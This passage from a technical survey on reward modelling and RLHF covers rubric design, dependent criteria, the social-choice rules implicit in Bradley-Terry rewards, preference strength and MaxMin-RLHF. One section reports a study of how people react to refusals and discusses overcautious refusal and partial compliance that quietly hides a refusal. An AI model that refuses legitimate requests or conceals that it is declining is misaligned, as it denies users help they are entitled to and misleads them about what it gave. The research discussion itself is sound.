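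Other rubrics contain redundant criteria. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined an existing dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random and retraining a grader changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points. To avoid this redundancy, the paper's method has a language model analyse both answers, quoting evidence from each, and then write only the criteria that explain why people preferred one of them. It discards any rubric that does not lead a grader to the recorded choice. This produces shorter rubrics, but it assumes that the recorded choice was right. If the annotator had imagined an office setting and the user was writing to a bereavement service, the rubric would state the wrong requirements.

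### Criteria that depend on one another

Even sound criteria can add up to a misleading score. If a reply gets the employer's leave policy wrong, clear instructions for taking leave are of little use, but a weighted sum still includes points for their clarity. Similarly, a penalty for leaving out a medical warning should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv and colleagues call this problem false credit propagation.

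Their method, GEAR, has a language model mark which criteria depend on others, then reduces the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on is probably unmet. For a criterion with one such dependency, the adjusted estimate is

q = p × (q₀ + (1 − q₀)λ)

Here p is the grader's original estimate for the criterion, q₀ is the estimate for the criterion it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that second criterion is unmet. The researchers set λ to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for criteria that apply only if a condition holds. Suppose the grader is 90% sure that the leave instructions are clear but only 10% sure that the policy is right. With a strong dependency, the credit for clarity falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25.

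Lv and colleagues trained two small models with different ways of adding up the criteria, and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning.

| How the criteria were combined | Average score, Qwen2.5-7B | Average score, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit unless the dependency is met | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Removing all credit did worse than ignoring dependencies, probably because one mistaken "no" from a grader can then cancel several correct judgements. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the one from the ordinary sum in 73% of the pairs that were not ties.

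A simpler remedy is to write each condition into the criterion itself and use the ordinary sum. This achieved about half of the gain, raising the average across both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. A developer could start by writing "explains how to take leave, according to the correct policy". Neither approach adds criteria that nobody thought of. The researchers checked 180 dependencies and found that 92% were valid, but they did not look for ones that the language model had missed.

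### Different ways to refuse

The user's purpose matters most when a request could be harmful. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people react when a model refuses. They wrote requests that could be innocent or malicious, such as one for classic jokes, and gave each participant a motive. The participant might be a humorist compiling a coffee-table book, or someone looking for jokes to turn against a particular group. The 480 participants made 3,840 judgements of five kinds of reply:

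- **Direct refusal:** declines without a reason.
- **Explained refusal:** declines and says why.
- **Redirection:** declines but offers something related.
- **Partial compliance:** gives general information without usable detail, and does not say that it is refusing.
- **Full compliance:** answers the request.

Participants liked full compliance best, whatever motive they had been assigned. Partial compliance came second, reducing positive ratings by less than half as much as direct refusal. How well the reply matched their expectations explained more of the variation in ratings than any other factor the researchers tested, and their assigned motive explained almost none.

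The researchers then scored the same kinds of reply with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. These often ranked partial compliance lowest of the four types of refusal. When the prompt revealed a malicious motive, several gave their highest score to a direct refusal, the type people liked least. The reward models also disagreed with one another. On a second set of requests that looked more harmful, two of them ranked full compliance first even when the motive was malicious.

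The reward models may still have been right in some cases. Users with a malicious purpose will be happier with a reply that helps them, so their approval is a poor guide. The low scores for partial compliance are harder to justify when the user's purpose is innocent or unknown. But partial compliance conceals the refusal, a drawback that satisfaction ratings may miss. Suppose a mourner asks which of their late father's medicines are dangerous. They might want to dispose of them safely, or they might be at risk of suicide. A deliberately vague answer would leave the first person thinking they had been told everything, and would do little for the second. A reply that explains how to return medicines to a pharmacy and asks how the user is coping would be better for both.

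The study has other limits. All the participants were in the United States, and they were playing a role. Each exchange was a single message and reply, whereas a model in a longer conversation could ask why the user wants to know.

### When to use remembered details

Many chatbots now store facts from earlier conversations, which gives them context that the current message lacks. But this extra context does not always improve a response. A user who once mentioned their father's death may not want to hear about it when they ask for a lasagne recipe.

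*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured how often people want a model to use personal memories in its answers. The study's 87 participants supplied their own ChatGPT queries and memories. For each query, the same model wrote one answer with access to relevant memories and one without, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the memories made the most difference. When the model was instructed to use memories where appropriate, participants preferred the answer with memories 39% of the time, preferred the one without 42% of the time, and rated the rest about the same. When it was encouraged to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

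Automatic judges chose answers with personal details much more often than participants did. Where participants had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memories 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a standard reward model given the memories chose it 81% of the time. Training a chatbot on the automatic judgements would probably make it mention personal details more often than users want.

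The researchers built a reward model that learns from the participants' choices. A language model proposed criteria from examples of what people had preferred, and the researchers fitted a weight to each one. In one run there were 12 criteria, three of them about memory. The model correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people whose data was not used to fit it, compared with 59.6% for a language model given the criteria without fitted weights. Adding the criteria about memory to the others raised accuracy by almost 6 points.

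The two largest weights in the reward were for headings and length, which are unrelated to memory. People tended to prefer the answer with memories when it had more headings than the other answer and when it was longer. The next largest weights were for whether the memories were relevant and whether the evidence justified the model's assumptions about the user. A chatbot trained on this reward might therefore learn to add headings before it learned to use memories tactfully. The researchers have not yet used this reward for training, and they fitted and tested it on only 291 comparisons.

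People may agree more readily on whether a stored preference is relevant than on what to do about it. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on this question, two annotators judged whether a stored preference applied in each of 400 situations and agreed on 99% of them. They agreed less often about which replies were acceptable.

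## What a single reward does when people disagree

Annotators who know the context and have stable preferences may still want different replies, and a single reward combines their choices under an unstated voting rule. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), every objective for learning from preferences contains such a rule. Researchers can identify it using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a group decision.

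### The Borda score

Take one prompt and a fixed pool of possible answers. Write p(y,y′) for the share of people who prefer answer y to answer y′. The Borda score of an answer, named after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, is the average share of people who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative:

Borda(y) = average over y′ of p(y,y′)

A Bradley-Terry reward ranks the answers exactly by their Borda scores under these conditions:

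- The data show the true value of p for every pair, as they would after unlimited comparisons.
- Both answers in each comparison come independently from the same pool.
- The reward model can give each answer any score, whatever it gives the others.
- Some set of finite scores minimises the loss. A small penalty on large scores guarantees this.

The proof is short. With r(y) for the reward, the loss is

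loss = − average over pairs of p(y,y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′))

At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Borda(y)

The left side is the average win rate that the fitted model predicts for y, so the model gets every answer's average right even if it gets individual pairs wrong. Now define f(t) as the average over y′ of σ(t − r(y′)). This function is the same for every answer, and it rises as t rises. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward, and the reverse. (An answer drawn against itself counts as a tie.)

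Halpern and colleagues trace the central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF.

### A majority preference that loses

Suppose annotators see three replies to the grieving user: a secular one, a religious one and a neutral one that only offers condolences. Ranking from best to worst, 51% of the annotators choose secular, neutral, religious, and the other 49% choose neutral, religious, secular.

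| Reply | Share who prefer it to each alternative | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49% (to secular), 100% (to religious) | 0.745 | 0.71 |
| Secular | 51% (to neutral), 51% (to religious) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Religious | 49% (to secular), 0% (to neutral) | 0.245 | −0.80 |

Each Borda score here is an average over the other two replies, and the rewards minimise the loss, with the secular reply's reward set to zero. The neutral reply gets the highest reward, although the secular reply is what social choice theorists call a Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each alternative. The fitted model predicts that 67% of people would choose the neutral reply over the secular one, but only 49% do. The model overestimates the neutral reply's support because a single set of scores can't reproduce all three splits, and everyone prefers the neutral reply to the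 religious one, which raises the neutral reply's score.

The neutral reply can win even when well over half of annotators prefer the secular one. If a share q of annotators holds the first ranking, the secular reply scores q and the neutral reply scores 1 − q/2, so the neutral reply wins as long as q is below two thirds.

Training the policy then widens the gap. If the starting model gives each of the three replies a third of the time and β = 1, the trained policy gives the neutral reply 58% of the time, the secular one 29% and the religious one 13%. With β = 0.2, the figures are 97%, 3% and almost nothing. If there are only two replies and annotators split 51 to 49, the rewards differ by only 0.04. But with β = 0.02, a policy that started out giving each reply half the time gives the more popular one 88% of the time after training.

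The reward determines how much more likely each answer becomes, not how common it ends up. The answer with the highest reward can still be rare after training if the starting model almost never writes it.

### Whether this is a good rule

The Borda score has the advantage of favouring answers most people can accept. In the example, everyone ranks the neutral reply first or second, while 49% rank the secular reply last. Avoiding the secular reply seems reasonable for a condolence message. The whole procedure also has some theoretical support. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 analysis, shows that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one if the training answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output. When the two distributions differ, some loss is unavoidable, but it stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

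One criticism of Borda's rule, noted by Halpern and colleagues, is that it can favour mildly acceptable answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. This matters more for a wedding toast than for a condolence, because a joke that nobody minds is often not very funny. Siththaranjan and colleagues saw the same tendency in a small simulation. Some options had a fixed value, while others had an equal chance of being worth twice their average value or nothing. The average value rose smoothly from the first kind to the second, but the Borda score dropped by about half where the risky options began, and the learned reward closely followed the Borda score.

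Another objection is that the result depends on answers that have no chance of winning. Nobody prefers the religious reply to the neutral one, but if the developer removes the religious reply from the pool, the secular reply wins by 51 to 49. So the developer's choice of which answers to show helps decide which one wins, and usually nobody makes that choice with voting in mind.

Annotators can exploit this. Suppose the 51% falsely report that they like the neutral reply least, giving the order secular, religious, neutral. The Borda scores become 0.51 for secular, 0.50 for religious and 0.49 for neutral, so the majority's preferred reply wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda's rule creates this incentive to misreport. Paid annotators who judge scattered prompts have little reason to misreport and no easy way to coordinate, but an organised group of users rating a chatbot's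 answers might have both a reason and a way to coordinate.

None of these arguments can take account of how much each group minds losing, because rankings do not record it.

Real reward models meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. Many prompts in preference datasets have a single comparison, and a useful reward model can't score each answer independently because it has to score answers it has never seen. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also cites an argument that elections have a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write unlimited answers and changes while developers collect the data. The theorem is best read as describing which way a Bradley-Terry reward leans when people disagree, not the exact ranking a particular reward model will learn.

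### Taking a majority vote first

Some developers collect several judgements of each pair and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that a reward fitted to majority labels ranks answers by Copeland's rule, which counts how many of the other answers each one beats in a majority vote. In the Borda formula, majority labels replace every p(y,y′) above one half with 1 and every one below with 0, so an answer's score changes from the average share of people who prefer it to the share of majority votes it wins.

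In the example, the secular reply wins two contests, the neutral reply one and the religious reply none, so the secular reply now gets the highest reward. Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, which avoids the complaint about overruled majorities. But it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so the 49% who ranked the secular reply last have no effect on the result.

Majority labels also remove the limit that disagreement places on the size of the rewards. When 49% of annotators disagree with a choice and their judgements are kept, a large gap between the two scores increases the loss on those judgements. Without disagreement or cycles in the labels, the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so only penalising large scores or stopping training early keeps the gaps finite. Larger gaps make the policy more one-sided for any given β.

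Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often respects majorities even without this step, because in practice usually only one person labels each pair. Every recorded split is then 1 or 0, so Borda's rule and Copeland's rule give the same ranking. They prove that if one answer beats all the others in such data, the reward model will rank it first, and they suggest this helps explain why RLHF works well.

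The result is correct, but the majority it refers to is a single annotator's label. Suppose a different random annotator labels each of the three pairs. The secular reply wins both of its comparisons 26% of the time (0.51 × 0.51), and the neutral reply wins both of its 49% of the time. In the remaining 25% of cases, secular beats neutral, neutral beats religious and religious beats secular, so all three get the same reward. A reward model fitted to the labels on one prompt would therefore rank the neutral reply first almost twice as often as the secular one. But a real reward model learns from many similar prompts at once. Single labels on a thousand such prompts would show roughly the same 51 to 49 split as a thousand labels on one prompt, so the rewards would again follow something close to Borda's rule.

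### Near-copies of an answer

The Borda score averages over the pool of answers, so it depends on how many versions of each answer the pool contains. Suppose 65% of annotators rank the replies secular, neutral, religious, and 35% rank them neutral, religious, secular. The neutral reply wins with a score of 0.675 to the secular reply's 0.65. If the developer then adds a second secular reply that differs from the first by one word, and annotators choose between the two at random, each secular reply scores 0.6 and the neutral reply drops to about 0.57, below both.

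| Pool | Secular | Neutral | Religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 0.65 | 0.675 | 0.175 |
| Two near-identical secular replies | 0.60 each | 0.567 | 0.233 |
| Two near-identical religious replies | 0.65 | 0.783 | 0.283 each |

The extra secular reply puts the secular version first, and an extra religious reply would have extended the neutral reply's lead, even though nobody's opinion has changed in either case. This problem is likely with language models because they tend to write the same few answers in slightly different words. The number of versions of each answer then depends partly on the model, not only on what people want.

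In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) propose that when a new answer is close enough to an existing one, a method should give the two nearly the same reward and barely change the reward of any other answer. They prove that the standard Bradley-Terry loss does not meet this requirement, even with a penalty on large rewards and accurate data on every pair of answers.

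Their remedy is to give each answer a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the pool. The loss for each comparison is then multiplied by both weights:

weighted loss = − sum over pairs of w(y) · w(y′) · p(y,y′) · log σ(r(y) − r(y′)) + a weighted penalty on large scores

They illustrate the weights with a square in which each point is a possible answer. Answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9,1) reduces the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, while the other two weights fall slightly to 0.34 and 0.24. In the example with two secular replies, the neutral reply would return to first place if the secular replies shared the weight that one had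 before.

The guarantee still rests on several assumptions. The data must give accurate shares for every pair, but in practice a generated answer often appears in just one comparison, so Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers. The method also needs an embedding, which represents each answer as a list of numbers, along with a measure of distance and a boundary for the space of possible answers. People's preferences must change only slightly between nearby answers. "May God comfort you" and "May time comfort you" might be close in an embedding but very different to a devout mourner. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer have to find duplicates but must decide what counts as similar.

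Procaccia and colleagues tested the idea on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the standard loss, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but after the researchers added near-copies, descriptions about art did. With the weighted loss, adding near-copies hardly changed the rewards. This shows that the problem can occur with a neural reward model and realistic text, but not how often. The researchers also say that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not divide so neatly into topics.

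A neural reward model will probably give two nearly identical replies similar scores without any special weighting, because their text is almost the same. But the more common kind of answer still takes up more of the comparisons, and that changes the other rewards.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

If every annotator prefers one answer to another, the reward should rank it higher. Social choice theorists call this unanimity, or Pareto optimality. Borda's rule satisfies this condition when each annotator has a consistent ranking, because anyone who prefers the worse answer to a third answer must also prefer the better answer to that third answer. A Bradley-Terry reward that can score each answer independently therefore satisfies it too.

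Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) showed in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the guarantee disappears when the reward model has limited parameters. They studied linear rewards, which multiply each feature of an answer by a weight and add up the results. A reward model is linear in this sense when developers freeze a language model and train only a final layer on top of it.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simple case that shows what goes wrong. In a version with invented numbers, a reward model sees only how practical and how warm a reply is:

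- Reply A scores 1 for practicality and 0 for warmth.
- Reply B scores 0 for both.
- Reply C scores −0.01 for practicality and 0.01 for warmth.

All the annotators value warmth twice as much as practicality. With weights of 0.5 and 1, A is worth 0.5 to them, C is worth 0.005 and B is worth 0, so they all rank the replies A, C, B.

Now suppose the squares of the reward model's two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve A, and these depend almost entirely on practicality. The loss is lowest when the weight on practicality is almost 1 and the weight on warmth is about 0.004. Reply C then scores about −0.01 and reply B scores 0, although everyone preferred C to B. The correct weights also satisfy the constraint, but they would make A's lead smaller. Keeping A's two large leads wide lowers the loss more than getting the tiny difference between B and C right.

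Reward models do not usually have such an explicit limit on their weights, but Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement can have the same effect. When annotators split over a pair, a large reward gap in either direction produces a high loss. The disputed comparisons therefore keep the weights small, which limits how well the model can fit the unanimous pair.

They also show that a more flexible reward is not a general solution. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, they construct a case with three annotators in which the reward reverses their preference on the only pair where all three agree. They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, a fixed width and a limit on the size of the parameters. However, the polynomial construction needs more answers as the degree rises, from eight for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. Every reward model of a fixed size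 therefore fails on some dataset, but this does not imply that a large model will fail on a typical one. Developers also often train the whole network, including the features, so the linear result describes their reward models poorly.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, used a dataset of rankings by groups of five people. Each person ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. The researchers repeatedly drew 500 of these groups and fitted a linear Bradley-Terry reward to 768 fixed features of each statement. The reward reversed 2.2% of the pairs on which all five people agreed, and 22.7% of those on which only a majority did.

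The first figure must come from the limits of the linear reward, since scores not restricted to a linear form would have ranked every unanimous pair correctly. The second is harder to interpret because Borda's rule also ranks some pairs against the majority. Nasipuri and colleagues then fitted a linear reward with a method that directly penalises reversed pairs, which cut the two figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. A linear reward could therefore do much better than the one fitted with the Bradley-Terry loss. But they measured all these errors on the pairs used for fitting, so the comparison does not show which reward would do better on new statements.

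The choice of data can also help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers point equally often in every direction and are all the same size. Neither condition holds in the example above, where the difference between A and B is about 70 times the difference between C and B. Real datasets are unlikely to come close to meeting them, given how rarely models offered a traditional answer in the Meta-led study of five countries. Even under these conditions, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

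Complete agreement is rare among many annotators but more common when the "voters" are a few written principles. Hollender and Kraiczy treat helpfulness and low toxicity as two voters, so unanimity fails when the less helpful and more toxic of two answers gets the higher reward. Developers can look for such failures by collecting new pairs of answers on which all annotators or principles agree and counting how many the reward model ranks the other way. The Community Alignment dataset could already be used for this test with people, since many of its annotators judged the same answers.

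## Measuring how strongly people care

Borda's rule and Copeland's rule both count who prefers which reply and ignore how strongly each person prefers it. Suppose 100 people compare two condolence messages, A and B, and each message's value to a person can range from 0 to 1. Sixty people find A better by 0.1, and 40 find B better by 0.9. If each person always picks their favourite, A wins 60 to 40. These choices don't record that B's supporters would gain 40 × 0.9 = 36 in total from getting the message they prefer, while A's supporters would gain only 60 × 0.1 = 6.

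### Adding up different people's benefits

The totals of 36 and 6 are meaningful only if strengths can be compared between people, so that B's supporters care nine times as much as A's. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins pressed the classic objection that no observation can establish this. If we multiplied all of one person's benefits by ten, that person would still make the same choices, so we can't tell from their behaviour which scale is right.

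Refusing to compare how strongly different people care also limits how their preferences can be combined. Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of basic conditions of fairness and efficiency. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1977 result that traces this impossibility to the assumption that strengths of preference can't be compared between people. Once some comparison is possible, averaging people's benefits becomes an option. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) argues that widely accepted axioms justify adding benefits up, though it notes that the theorem behind this concerns gambles rather than certain outcomes. The best-known theorem of this kind, by John Harsanyi, leads to a weighted sum but does not determine how much weight each person gets.

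In everyday life, people constantly compare how strongly they and others care about things. Few would doubt that a mourner hurt by a message minds more than a reader who finds one phrase clumsy. Exact figures for these reactions, such as 0.1 and 0.9, are much harder to defend.

### What the frequencies reveal

Real people do not always pick their favourite, and their inconsistency carries some information about strength. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

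P(a person picks A) = σ(η × (benefit of A − benefit of B))

The number η (eta) measures how reliably a difference in benefit affects someone's choices. At η = 0, everyone chooses at random. If one answer is worth 1 to someone and the other is worth 0, they pick the better one 88% of the time at η = 2 and almost always at η = 10. In the example with 60 and 40 people, which message wins depends on η.

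| η | Chance that an A supporter picks A | Chance that a B supporter picks B | Share of all choices that go to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57% | 94% | 37% |
| 10 | 73% | Over 99.9% | 44% |
| 20 | 88% | Over 99.9% | 53% |
| No limit (always the favourite) | 100% | 100% | 60% |

When η is low, many of the 60 pick B by chance because they hardly care, so B wins. A takes the lead once η exceeds about 16.

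The frequencies still cannot identify the better answer in general. Halpern and colleagues explain that this would require the chance of choosing an answer to rise linearly with its advantage, but the logistic curve flattens out. At η = 10, an advantage of 0.5 already produces the expected choice more than 99% of the time, so an advantage of 1 looks almost the same. Suppose 32% of people find A better by 1 and 68% find B better by 0.1. The choices split 50–50, although A is worth 0.32 on average and B only 0.07. If we swap the names of the answers, B becomes far better but the choices still split 50–50, so the two populations can't be told apart from the frequencies alone.

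*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if the data doesn't identify who made each judgement, no method that minimises an average loss over that data can reliably estimate even how much the strength of people's preferences varies.

### How much benefit this can cost

Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss with a quantity called distortion:

distortion = the largest possible value, over all populations, of (best achievable average benefit / average benefit obtained)

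A distortion of 1 means a method always finds the best answer. If A and B are each worth nothing to the people who prefer the other, choosing A in the first example gives a ratio of 36/6, or 6.

When each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2. For example, if the population above is offered 98 more answers that everyone values exactly as they value B, people split 50–50 on every pair, and a developer can only guess which of the 100 answers is A. Most guesses yield a value of 0.07, while A would yield 0.32, about 4.6 times as much. As the majority's preference weakens further and the minority shrinks to keep the split even, this ratio approaches 5, which is η/2.

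Standard reward learning picks the Borda winner when there is no KL penalty. Its distortion lies between order η and order η², which means that it grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to its square. The exact formulas give these limits:

| η | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
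| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 25 |

In the worst case, the loss is therefore small if people choose inconsistently but can be large if they choose decisively. Many populations would lose much less. Even these worst cases are better than the classic result for people who always pick their favourite, where the Borda winner can be worse than the best answer by any factor. The next section explains a training method that reaches the lowest possible distortion.

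The KL penalty can make the outcome worse. In one of Gölz and colleagues' constructions, one of three answers is popular and appears in most comparisons, but the starting model almost never writes it. The reward model fits the comparisons with that answer closely and ranks the other two in the wrong order. Because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, the policy has to choose between those two, and the loss can grow exponentially with η. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* traces this growth to the mismatch between the compared answers and the starting model's own. Without that mismatch, a version of RLHF that limits extreme rewards has a distortion of order η.

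The same problem affects public rankings of chatbots. Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site's top-ranked chatbot could therefore be much less useful on average than a lower-ranked one.

### Asking a second question

A 50–50 split can mean that nobody cares or that two halves of the population care intensely and disagree. Asking everyone the same question again separates the two cases. Indifferent people will repeat their first choice about half the time, while people with strong preferences will almost always repeat it. The test works less well if people remember their first answer and want to seem consistent.

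*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person's benefit from an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as warmth or religious content, and that developers can produce two answers that differ in any chosen mix of features. If one person judged many random pairs, the average difference between the chosen and rejected answers would point in the direction of that person's weights. If many people each judge one pair, the same calculation gives the population's average weights, which are enough to find the answer with the highest average benefit.

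This is consistent with the finding that one comparison per person is not enough, because it relies on a further assumption that the squares of each person's weights add up to 1. Someone who barely distinguishes A from B must then care a lot about some other feature, and comparisons involving that feature will reveal it. But this means that how strongly people care relative to one another is assumed rather than measured. A person who cares intensely about every feature counts exactly as much as one who hardly cares about any of them.

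Even under these assumptions, one comparison from each person cannot show how unequal the benefits are. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a developer who cares about fairness would prefer the first. The developer could score each answer by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from its average. With a multiple of 0.5, the first answer scores 2 and the second 1.5.

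Two comparisons per person are enough to calculate such scores. The comparisons show, for example, whether people who choose a religious reply to one prompt also tend to choose one for another. Ge and colleagues prove that, with enough people, two comparisons from each person reveal the whole distribution of weights, even if people choose with Bradley-Terry noise.

Developers would need to record which judgements came from the same person, which they could do by giving each person a pseudonym. Producing answers that differ in every possible direction would be harder, because models tend to give similar answers.

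### Choosing the best of three

Developers can also learn more from a single question by adding a third reply. Suppose a secular, a neutral and a religious reply score −1, 0 and 1 for religious content and are otherwise equally good. In one population, nobody cares about religious content. In another, half the people give it a weight of 3 and the other half give it −3. Both populations split 50–50 on every pair of replies. But when people pick the best of all three, a third of the first population and 5% of the second pick the neutral reply.

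*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. If each person chooses once from three answers, their choices identify the distribution of weights. This requires that benefits are again weighted sums, that people choose with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, and that the data contain enough people and enough variety in the answers. Strength here means consistency, so someone who chooses carefully looks the same as someone who cares a great deal.

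*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result without assuming weighted sums. It assumes instead that people's benefits from the answers follow a joint normal distribution, in which liking one answer may be correlated with liking another. These correlations can be learned from choices among three answers but not from pairwise choices. The result is less useful for finding the answer with the highest average benefit. Because a normal distribution is symmetric, the answer that most people prefer in a pair always has the higher average, so the assumption rules out a case like the 60 and the 40.

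Annotators take longer to read a third answer, but some developers already show them three or more. Halpern and colleagues note that developers often break rankings of several answers into separate pairs before training. Developers who don't track which pairs came from the same ranking lose extra information they have already collected.

### How long people take to choose

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Echenique and colleagues use this to estimate average benefit with the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of decisions in psychology. It treats a person's evidence as a random walk that drifts towards the better answer at speed v, the difference in benefit. The person chooses when the walk reaches a boundary at distance b on either side. This gives

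chance of picking the better answer = σ(2bv)

average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

The first line is the Bradley-Terry model with η = 2b. At η = 20, where A beat B by 53% to 47%, the 60 people with a slight preference take 76 units of time on average, and the 40 with a strong preference take 11. The estimator gives each choice a weight based on its time t, which for fast choices is close to b/t − 1/b. A choice made after 11 units counts for about 0.8, and one made after 76 units for about 0.04. The weighted choices are positive for one answer and negative for the other, and Echenique and colleagues prove that their average approaches the true average difference in benefit. One choice from each anonymous person is enough, even if b is unknown, and the distortion falls to 1.

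They tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later, aiming to recover the average of the participants' preferences from anonymous choices. Using 5,000 choices, the estimated direction of these preferences was about 4 degrees off with response times and 6 or 7 degrees off without them. The improvement was small because the ordinary method was already close. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports a significant improvement over choices alone on benchmarks of people's preferences between images.

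People can take in an image or a sum of money at a glance, but with chatbot answers, much of the recorded time would be reading time. The method can allow for a delay before the decision starts, but the delay would vary with the length of the answers and the reader's fluency. An annotator who reads slowly in a second language could seem not to care. The main theorem also assumes that everyone has the same boundary b, so a cautious person would seem indifferent. Developers could compare each annotator's times with that person's own average, but this would also hide differences in how much people care about the replies overall.

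### Asking people directly

Developers can instead ask annotators how much better one answer is than another. *ResponseRank* (2025) examines such ratings as a signal of preference strength, along with response times and agreement between annotators. There is some evidence that the ratings reflect how strongly people care. In the small repeat test on chatbot memory, for example, strong preferences were more stable than weak ones.

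*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways to use these grades in training. One requires a larger gap between the scores when the preference is strong, as Meta did for Llama 2. The other multiplies each comparison's loss by the stated strength. If everyone graded honestly, the second method would give A's supporters a total weight of 6 and B's supporters 36. The reward model would then predict that B wins 86% of the time, so B would get the higher reward despite having fewer supporters.

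This depends on people using the scale in the same way. A 1995 comparison of how students use rating scales found that those in Japan and China chose the midpoint more often than North Americans, and those in the United States chose the extremes more often. If B's supporters come from a group that avoids extremes and report 0.1 instead of 0.9, their total falls to 4 and A wins. Developers could rescale each annotator's grades to have the same average and spread. That would correct for different habits, but it would also treat everyone as caring equally overall, as does the assumption about weights in Ge and colleagues' proof.

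Grades also give people a reason to exaggerate. If A's supporters all report a strength of 1, they win by 60 to 36. If B's supporters then do the same, the result is 60 to 40, the same as a simple vote count. As with misreported rankings, the risk comes mainly from organised users. Limiting the number of "strong" grades per person would discourage exaggeration, since using one on a trivial comparison would leave fewer for the comparisons that matter.

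Another defence is to combine the judgements differently. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a learner based on the median of several estimates and designed for annotators who manipulate their choices. Exaggeration has little effect on a median, because moving an extreme value further out leaves the middle where it was. For the same reason, strong preferences have little effect even when people report them honestly. If 60 people favour A by 0.1 and 40 favour B by 0.9, the median is 0.1 in favour of A.

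## Methods that keep disagreement in the training objective

Measuring how strongly people care still leaves developers with a single score for each answer. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the secular reply to the grieving user and 40% prefer the religious one. After ordinary training, a policy that started out giving each reply half the time gives the secular one 60% of the time when β is 1, but 98% when β is 0.1. How often the model gives the reply that the 40% prefer therefore depends on β, a penalty weight that developers usually set for other reasons. Several newer methods include the disagreement in the training objective.

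### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train the policy for whichever group it currently serves worst. With r_u for the reward of group u, the objective is

maximise (the lowest E[r_u(x,y)] of any group) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

To find the groups of annotators, the method starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, each update uses the reward of the group with the lowest average score.

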